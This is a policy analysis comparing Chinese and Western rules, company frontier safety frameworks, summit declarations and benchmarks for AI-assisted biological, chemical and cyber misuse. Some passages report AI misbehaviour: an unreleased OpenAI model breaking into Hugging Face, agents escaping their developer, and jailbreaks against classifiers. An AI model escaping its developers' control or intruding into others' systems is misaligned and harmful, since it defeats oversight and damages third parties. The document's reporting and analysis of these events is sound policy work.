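In September 2026 six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball describes it as self-regulation that relies on independent audits and internal controls (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the published deadlines is specific to biology,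 chemistry or hacking.

### The bills before Congress

Congress has three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which was law in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- **FRONTIER Act.** Independent organisations would check the models. It contains no binding federal safety standards.
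- **MONITOR Act.** Independent organisations would also do the checking, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models against standards set by the government. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and CAISI could require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

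The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. It is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, though just one sponsor is a Republican.

Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR's licensing would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, even though the administration's own order disclaims licensing. If they are right, American developers already have less freedom to refuse than "voluntary" implies.

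The bills' treatment of state laws has also changed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, aimed for uniform national standards to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the December versions would override stronger state laws, so the rules in California and New York could remain in force alongside a federal law.

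### The British institute and the Five Eyes warning

When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, it said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse. The government said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. These priorities are almost the reverse of those in China's compulsory test bank, where political content comes first.

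The British institute does not rank biological, chemical and cyber risks in a fixed order. It tests models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to demand access or stop a release. A model crossing a British threshold therefore serves as a warning to the developer and to ministers, who would have to persuade the company to act.

Britain joined a much blunter warning about cyberattack from the Five Eyes, its intelligence partnership with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), released on 22 June, the heads of the five countries' cyber agencies wrote that frontier models would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". No president or prime minister signed the statement, so it is expert advice and commits no government to a new law.

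In the agencies' threat model, AI lowers the barriers for malicious actors and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack. The victims are companies and public bodies with old or exposed systems. The agencies leave most of the defence to these organisations, urging them to install updates faster, replace unsupported systems, restrict access and rehearse for a breach. They also want secure design to become standard practice, but they do not ask AI developers to restrict what their models will do.

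China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, implied the same remedy of defence at home in his September article.

### Where Western governments disagree

The EU and the two American states put legal duties on developers, while the White House and the British government rely mainly on cooperation. Supporters of voluntary testing can argue that it is quick to set up and that intelligence agencies can test models using secret knowledge of real attacks. The Trump administration says that burdensome regulation would stifle innovation. But a company may refuse voluntary testing or withdraw from it. In practice the same few American developers face all of these regimes, so the lack of a legal duty matters most if one of them stops cooperating or a less cooperative company catches up.

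The United States and the EU also differ in how much they disclose. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American benchmark with the EU's public criteria for classifying risk. Keeping the benchmark secret gives attackers less information, but outsiders cannot judge whether the NSA has set the threshold too high or compare it with a Chinese threshold.

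Western governments also differ over whether China is part of the risk. The American Action Plan is the most explicit, calling for CAISI to look for backdoors and other malign behaviour in adversaries' AI systems and to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions. Executive Order 14409 refers only to "adversaries", and mainly as thieves of American technology. However, Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that a model with a "covered" designation would be a strong candidate for export controls. A test of a model's hacking ability could therefore also help decide whether foreign customers, including Chinese ones, are allowed to have it.

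The European and US state rules apply regardless of a developer's nationality. A Chinese company that offers a sufficiently powerful model in the EU has the same duties as an American one, and SB 53 defines developers by computing power and revenue. However, SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the US federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. A foreign government programme that obtained help from a covered model would therefore fall within the law's threat model, but a lawful US federal programme would not.

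The Five Eyes agencies named no country in their June statement. In August, ministers from the same five countries put state threats and AI under separate headings in the Home Office's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026).

| Jurisdiction | Rank of biological, chemical and cyber misuse | Threshold | Test | Duty on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Equal, alongside loss of control and manipulation | Each provider sets its acceptable risk in advance | Provider assesses all three | Binding under the AI Act; the Code is an optional way to comply |
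| California | Equal, but the cyber clause covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage; developers set capability thresholds | Developer tests under its own published framework | Binding; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | Same as California | Same harm definition as California | Same framework duty as California | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
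| US federal government | CAISI covers all three; the 2026 order covers only cyber | Classified, for cyber only | CAISI and the NSA, by agreement | No general duty to submit models |
| United Kingdom | All three are priorities, with no fixed order | None in law | AI Security Institute, by agreement | None |

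## What do Chinese and Western developers commit to?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a frontier safety framework, in which they promise stronger protection once a model can do certain dangerous things. Chinese companies have jointly promised to test their models for misuse, but without saying what result would make them hold a model back. The nearest Chinese equivalent of a Western framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, and no company has to adopt it. Western companies also have a good deal of freedom, because they write their own frameworks and can rewrite them. Anthropic did so in February 2026, and OpenAI announced a rewrite that August.

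### How a framework works

A developer names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it and tests each new model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back until they are good enough.

Developers set thresholds in advance because a company with a finished model and a launch date has strong reasons to find a worrying test result acceptable. A threshold makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. Thresholds are usually written in words, so someone at the company still has to judge whether a test result, which is usually a number, meets them.

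Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an AI ability only if it can measure the ability and trace a plausible path from it to severe harm. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and attackers must have been unable to cause it with older tools, such as those of 2021. Three areas meet these criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological weapons as a research topic but does not formally track them. Within biology and chemistry, it gives priority to biological tests and uses their results as a guide to both.

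OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would meet the threshold in California's law but not OpenAI's. The company's other safety measures also cover smaller harms.

### Whom the thresholds describe

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI's thresholds below date from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

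| Threshold | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Helps people with a basic technical background create known threats | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
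| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly helps people with, for example, a science degree to create or obtain, and use, weapons with catastrophic potential | None |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replaces the rare specialist whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon | None |
| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale (also covers nuclear and radiological weapons) | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

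OpenAI and Anthropic both describe the "novice" as someone with basic technical training who lacks the specialist skill to make a weapon. OpenAI connects its High threshold to terrorism by non-state actors. Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework describes a similar attacker, an extremist or terrorist who uses a model to gain know-how. On biological and chemical weapons, American companies and Chinese standards drafters are therefore concerned about at least one of the same kinds of attacker.

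Developers' commitments mention states less often. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop CBRN weapons, according to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The current policy instead describes a "well-resourced team", such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Such a team could work for a government or a terrorist group. For AI that automates research in fields such as weapons development, Anthropic does mention states, recommending that developers guard against users backed by even top-tier states.

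Anthropic's policy has no separate cyber threshold, although China's state security minister named the company's Mythos model as a danger to Chinese infrastructure. The policy doesn't cover everything Anthropic does about misuse. The company has a separate usage policy and handles the requirements of California's law, which include cyberattacks, in other documents. To meet its legal obligations, OpenAI has likewise written a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the same four risks as the EU's Code of Practice. Regulators may therefore hold these companies to different documents from the ones the public debates.

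The thresholds are loosely defined and leave gaps. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 text, points out that the High threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. It also objects that the cyber threshold depends on automation, since AI could make human hackers far more effective before it replaces them. California's cyber clause has a similar gap.

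Developers also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's biological help with the tools available in 2021, before the public had capable chatbots. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a baseline that includes the best AI models of 2023. A model's help looks smaller against the later baseline, so two companies could test the same model honestly and report different amounts of uplift.

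### What OpenAI did when a model crossed the line

The review called OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber extremely high, but OpenAI had a model at that level within about 17 months of publishing the threshold.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, partly by having other systems read the model's written reasoning.

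Eleven days later OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework, most of which it had written in December 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company had paused about two weeks of training for deployment and put its largest training run on hold. New monitoring, which checks every fragment of text a model produces and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, added about 20 per cent to computing costs. OpenAI took these measures partly because of Astra and partly because a different, unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face. The company had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

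On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. It planned to limit the model's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and warned that its safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse. Two days later it released the model to the public. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as the most capable the company had broadly deployed.

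OpenAI released the model 27 days after the first warning, even though it had crossed the highest cyber threshold. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether that period included the halt the framework calls for, because OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate and when it has specified them. The threshold clearly had some effect, since the company gave up training time and computing power.

At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on a frontier model. This would move the main safety check from release to training, which makes sense for a model that can break into other computers while still in testing. It would do less to stop malicious customers,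 who only get access to the model after release.

### Why Anthropic changed its promises

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 of its policy replaced this promise with one list of protections it plans to provide regardless of competitors and another of measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally.

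Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. This is a serious argument, particularly if the next-best model comes from a company with few safeguards, but any company can make it about its competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, produced by the research organisation SaferAI before this rewrite, warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

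Anthropic still promises to delay its work in some cases, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. But "highly capable" here refers to automating AI research, so a model that could help someone make a known biological weapon would not by itself trigger that promise.

The policy also leaves Anthropic free to pause for other reasons. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A company can do more than it commits to in its framework, so the framework is a poor guide to whether it will do more or less than it promised.

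### The Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as an example for other developers to adopt. That version divides risk into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks (harm to society as a whole). Its threat scenarios cover where a model operates, who or what poses the threat, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. This comes closer to a full threat model than a threshold based on ability alone does.

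*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of threshold in the framework. A yellow line is an early warning. A developer whose model approaches one should strengthen protection and add oversight before going further. A red line marks unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to restrictions on further development or public release. The framework sets detailed thresholds for cyber offence, biological threats and loss of control.

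Under the framework, developers should also predict a model's abilities before they build it. They should base these predictions on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used in training. They should then test the model before release and keep monitoring it afterwards.

The Shanghai framework resembles Western frameworks in substance as well as wording. Both kinds of document set tests for dangerous abilities and attach consequences to the results, and both treat biology and hacking as central cases. But OpenAI and Anthropic wrote rules for themselves, and California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The Shanghai framework offers rules to companies that did not write them and have no duty to use them.

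### What Chinese companies have signed and published

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The China AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed trade body, organised the commitments. The companies promised to assess models before making them public and to keep testing them throughout their life. The testing includes red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The companies also promised to promptly address vulnerabilities and other risks.

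These are promises to test models, but they set no thresholds. A company could find that its model gives excellent advice on nerve agents and still release it without breaking these promises, either after spending a week improving its refusals or after deciding that no change was necessary.

The companies updated the commitments in July 2025, and five more joined. Signatories now promise to strengthen how they assess the risk that people will abuse AI in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse. The phrase could well include biology, though it isn't mentioned explicitly.

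The published evidence of testing is thin, and much of it concerns refusals. A refusal test checks whether a model declines a dangerous request. A capability test checks how much help the model could give if someone got round the refusal, which matters more when anyone can download the model and retrain it. The four companies differ in what they have made public:

- **DeepSeek** has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence, but did not publish the results. The safety tests that accompanied its September 2025 article in *Nature* mainly measured harmful answers and resistance to jailbreaks, meaning tricks that get round a model's refusals.
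- **Alibaba** released Qwen3Guard in September 2025, a model that labels unsafe questions and answers. Its categories include violence, illegal acts and politically sensitive topics. This is a tool for filtering conversations, so it reveals little about what Alibaba's main models can do.
- **Zhipu**, now also known as Z.AI, signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024, which asked companies to publish frameworks. Its staff later worked with Concordia AI on the 2026 risk framework for open-weight models.
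- **Moonshot** included chemical and biological weapons and cybercrime in the red teaming it published for Kimi K2 in July 2025. These were again tests of whether the model would comply with harmful requests.

By late 2025, Chinese developers had acknowledged tests for dangerous capabilities but had not adopted them systematically. Some of the more specific work came from outside the companies. In November 2025, CAICT assessed fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could obtain complete attack code. OpenAI and Anthropic have a similar concern about how much their models could help novices in biology.

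Since then, Moonshot has removed cyberattack material from the training data of a model it released in October 2026, so at least one Chinese company has accepted a less capable model in order to limit misuse. The open-weight framework also gives developers a more suitable template than documents written for models that run on a company's own servers. Yet in September 2026 a CAC official was still describing regular professional testing as an urgent need, which suggests that companies were not yet doing it routinely.

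Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators should require both catastrophic-risk tests and frontier safety frameworks. They argue that the frameworks would fit into the first two phases of China's existing emergency system, prevention and monitoring. Developers would set thresholds and safeguards during prevention and run the tests during monitoring. Using the existing system may be the most practical route in China, because officials already know it and AI has been on the national emergency plan's monitoring list since February 2025.

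### One model under each set of rules

Suppose a developer finds that its new model substantially helps people with basic scientific training produce a known biological agent that could kill many people. The model can't design new agents.

At OpenAI, the model would reach the High level. The company would have to secure the weights to its High standard and add equally strong safeguards against misuse before releasing the model outside the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group would advise on whether the protection was sufficient. OpenAI's leaders could accept or reject that advice, and a board committee would oversee the decision. OpenAI could continue developing the model throughout, because its duty to halt applies only at the Critical level.

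Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons would apply, and the company would have to maintain or improve its existing protections. These include classifiers, separate AI models that check for dangerous questions and answers. In Anthropic's 2024 design, one group of classifiers works while the user waits, and a slower group examines conversations afterwards. If someone finds a jailbreak, staff patch it and retrain the classifiers. A vetted researcher with a legitimate need could get an exemption.

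Anthropic also tests this protection by attacking it. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it built an automated system to find jailbreaks and compared it with outside participants in its bug bounties, which reward people for finding them. The comparison used attacks on Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the participants together, and Anthropic counted the goal as met in October. If a new model were significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic would also publish an analysis of its risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy would make the final decision on release.

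Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level to try to catch such a model earlier. It would then draw up a response plan and, before a wide release, review a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer would have to decide whether the model's help to these users added enough expected harm to count as severe. To do that, it would need to test the model and estimate how many users would try and how many would succeed.

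The Shanghai framework could be stricter than any of these. One of its red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", which almost describes this model. Read literally, the framework might require the developer to restrict the model's release or further development where OpenAI and Anthropic would allow release with safeguards. In practice, much would depend on the tests. Zhang and colleagues mention WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biological research. Neither tests beginners in a laboratory, so the developer would have to judge whether high scores meant that the model lowered barriers.

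A company following only the Chinese joint commitments would have to assess the model, carry out red teaming and take timely measures against the risk, but it would decide for itself what was enough. If it planned to publish the weights, it would also have to consider that users could remove the model's refusals, which the commitments do not cover.

### How outside graders scored the frameworks

In 2025, SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies, none of them Chinese. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise the people responsible.

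In SaferAI's assessment, Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. These are poor marks, although the standard is demanding for a young industry. SaferAI calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms, and most reserved the right to decide later about major steps such as a pause. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most did very little to look for dangers outside familiar categories such as CBRN and cyber offence.

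SaferAI marked companies' documents and did not check whether they kept their promises. It looked for the presence of a commitment more than its quality. Anthropic's 34 per cent is for a policy the company has since replaced. A company that tests carefully but publishes little would score badly, which could matter for DeepSeek if reports of its unpublished tests are right.

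## What have China and Western governments agreed in writing?

China has signed three of the four main declarations from the international AI summits since 2023. It did not sign the Seoul statement of 2024, the only one of the four that describes AI helping people make chemical or biological weapons. In 2026 the United States and China began their own dialogue. Their official accounts of what the two presidents discussed mention risks, misuse and incidents, but no specific kind of attack.

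### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States, the European Union and more than two dozen other countries, as The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) recounts. The signatories warned that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether intended or not. They were "especially concerned" about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

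The declaration does not mention chemical weapons. It refers to "biotechnology" without specifying a threat, so the wording could cover a laboratory accident as well as a terrorist attack. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but each government would write policies to suit its own circumstances.

Ministers meeting in Seoul in May 2024 were much more precise. They wrote that AI could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. This wording specifies the type of attacker and roughly how much AI would have to help. The ministers also planned to work on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit.

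Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the Seoul statement. Chinese officials took part in the meeting, but China did not sign. That is only weak evidence that China disagreed about the danger, because 16 months later TC260 described much the same attacker as the Seoul statement in version 2.0 of its framework. The Chinese company Zhipu also signed the separate company commitments in Seoul.

The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 no longer warns about biological, chemical or cyber attack, and it contains no thresholds. It praises the work done at Bletchley and Seoul, and covers access to AI, jobs, energy use and information integrity. China and the EU signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit, while the British government said the statement did not deal adequately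 with harder questions of national security.

More than 80 countries, including China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. The United States and Britain also endorsed it, after declining to sign the Paris summit statement a year earlier. The declaration calls for secure and trustworthy AI in general terms and relies on voluntary measures.

| Summit text | China | United States | United Kingdom | What it contains on biological, chemical and cyber misuse |
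|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | AI that helps non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons |
| Paris, 2025 | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign | Nothing specific |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | General language on AI security |

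Therefore, none of these summit texts that both China and the United States signed explicitly warns about AI-assisted weapons. The Bletchley Declaration comes closest, with its reference to biotechnology.

Governments remained concerned about these risks after Seoul. Between the Paris and New Delhi summits, the EU's Code of Practice required risk assessments to cover CBRN threats and cyber offence, and TC260 wrote its most detailed passage on weapons. The detail moved into each side's own documents, while the summits grew larger and covered their hosts' other interests, such as economic development.

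Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

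### The May summit in Beijing

The United States and China had already held one round of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls. Later that year, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) explains that the planned second round never took place after Trump returned to office.

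The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. During the visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models".

Bessent describes a threat from attackers other than the two governments. Fudan University interprets this as a way to move the dialogue from military rivalry to a threat both countries could acknowledge, such as terrorists or criminals using an advanced model to attack banks. Bessent proposes controlling who gets the models, which is difficult for any country whose developers publish their models' weights.

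China's announcement, on 19 May, was far vaguer. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that the two presidents had "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo wanted the two countries to promote the development of AI and improve its governance. He did not mention non-state actors, misuse or any particular risk.

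The Chinese announcement neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent's description, which came from a television interview, not a joint text. Before the visit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had said that the two sides should "check brakes before setting off", a sign that China would discuss safety. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* interpreted his remark as leaving room for a wider range of safety issues than Bessent had named.

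Outside experts were much more willing to name the dangers. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote just before the summit that AI could extend cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors. Analysts quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* described AI-designed bioweapons and the hacking of national infrastructure as concerns that both presidents shared. These are experts' judgements of what the governments fear, not a record of what they agreed.

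Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July at the latest, but they took place in September, during trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), published on 21 September, called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described them as the two countries' first AI dialogue, although the Geneva meeting had taken place two years earlier.

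The American side's proposal for these talks was an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, and Bessent concentrated on setting it up (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### Two accounts of the September summit

Trump and Xi met in the Oval Office for about 90 minutes on 24 September 2026. China's foreign ministry released a readout, an official summary of the conversation. The American record is the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which came out the following day and covers the outcomes of the whole visit. The passages on AI differ considerably:

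| Subject | China's readout | White House fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | AI | "Super intelligence" |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Misuse | Xi speaks of jointly preventing "misuse and abuse" | Absent |
| Human control | Xi says AI must stay under it | Absent |
| Channel for incidents | Absent | The two countries agreed to establish one |
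| Next exchange | No date | By November 2026 |
| Biological, chemical or cyber attack | Absent | Absent |

The only point in common between the White House announcement and the Chinese readout is that the two governments will talk about risks and benefits. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese readout still uses "AI".

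The line on misuse is also weak evidence of agreement, because it is a proposal from Xi that the readout does not record Trump accepting. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two sides "can" continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse and abuse. In the remarks the readout attributes to Trump, he supports dialogue and cooperation on AI but does not mention misuse. The English wording also leaves unclear whether Xi meant only malicious use.

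A few hours earlier, Trump had written on social media that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). He apparently preferred to prosecute people who misuse AI rather than put new limits on the models. His June executive order took the same approach, telling prosecutors to prioritise AI-assisted break-ins.

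His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then ruled out moving from dialogue towards "global governance". As Lee noted, neither country agreed to slow anything down.

The incident channel is the most practical result of the summit, but its value against misuse depends on what counts as an incident, which the fact sheet does not define. If the word means an AI agent escaping from its developer, as OpenAI's agents did before breaking into Hugging Face, the channel would deal mainly with loss of control. If it also covers a criminal group caught using a model to attack a power grid, or an extremist who has got detailed help with a pathogen, the channel could give the other country time to prepare.

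By mid-November Bessent had said only that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

### Has the dialogue met again?

The two governments planned to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen in November, around a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). An exchange about testing could well cover weapons and hacking, because CAISI already tests American models for both.

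Three days later, MacCarthy (2026) expected the talks to go ahead just before the presidents met.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, reproduced in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for closer communication to guard against the "security risks" of AI and to keep it under human control. The account does not include the September phrase about misuse and abuse. If "security risks" translates *anquan*, it could mean accidents as well as misuse. The account also says that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

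The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account mentions only the general principle of human control, not an agreement on military decisions.

Neither account describes a separate meeting of officials, so it is unclear whether the dialogue met as planned or whether anyone compared testing methods. By then, both presidents had reportedly reached a definite position on only two AI subjects, nuclear weapons (under Biden in 2024) and military decisions. These subjects concern how the two governments use AI in their own forces, whereas Bessent had originally presented the dialogue as a way to keep AI from non-state actors.

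In the same November interview, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He said attackers were using these models in cyberattacks, but AsiaOne does not report who he thought the attackers were. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

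## What do tests of Chinese and Western models measure?

Some specialists in China and the United States use the same benchmarks to test AI models on hacking and biology. Testers in China and Britain have found that leading models beat human experts at some written laboratory tasks. In American tests, Chinese models do worse than American ones at hacking but answer more questions about sensitive biology. Chinese state bodies, however, mostly test whether models follow Chinese law and refuse harmful requests. Few published tests in China or the United States measure how much a model helps a real person to do harm.

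### Ability and refusal

Capability tests measure the best performance a model can give on a dangerous task, or on a safer one like it, such as breaking into a practice server, so testers may switch off the filters around the model. For refusal tests, they leave the filters on and often add jailbreaks to see whether the model still refuses.

Tests of refusal and tests of knowledge can give opposite impressions of a model's risk. A weak model may answer every question about toxins but get most of them wrong, while a strong one may refuse them all but still hold knowledge that an attacker could obtain in another way.

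The right test depends on the threat. A refusal test suits an amateur using a commercial chatbot, who has to get past the company's filters. An extremist group that runs a downloaded model can remove its refusals, so only a test of the model's ability is useful. For a state programme with its own scientists, the test needs to show whether the model helps experts do something new. A refusal test will also miss an AI agent that attacks a system to finish a harmless task.

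### Concordia AI's risk index

In late 2025 Concordia AI launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. It tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

Concordia AI runs two sets of benchmarks in each domain. One produces a capability score and the other a safety score, which depends partly on how often the model refuses harmful questions. The Risk Index combines the two scores, and is highest for models with high capability and low safety scores.

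In the first report, the highest index reached by any model rose over a year by 31 per cent in cyber offence, 38 per cent in biology, 17 per cent in chemistry and 50 per cent in loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four domains. Those for the Chinese DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families rose early and then fell in the three misuse domains, while the index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. Grok, from the American company xAI, had the steepest rise in loss of control. In these results, a model's country of origin is therefore not a reliable guide to its safety.

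GPT and Claude were among the most capable models but scored low on risk because their safeguards were strong. Counting safeguards makes sense for a chatbot on a company's servers, but less so for a model with open weights, because a user who removes the refusals also removes most of what the safety score measures. For open-weight models, the capability score alone is probably a better guide to misuse risk.

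Refusal scores also depend heavily on the questions. When Concordia AI tested models on two sets of harmful biological questions, 40 per cent of the models refused more than four-fifths of the questions in SciKnowEval, but only 15 per cent refused that large a share in SOSBench-Bio.

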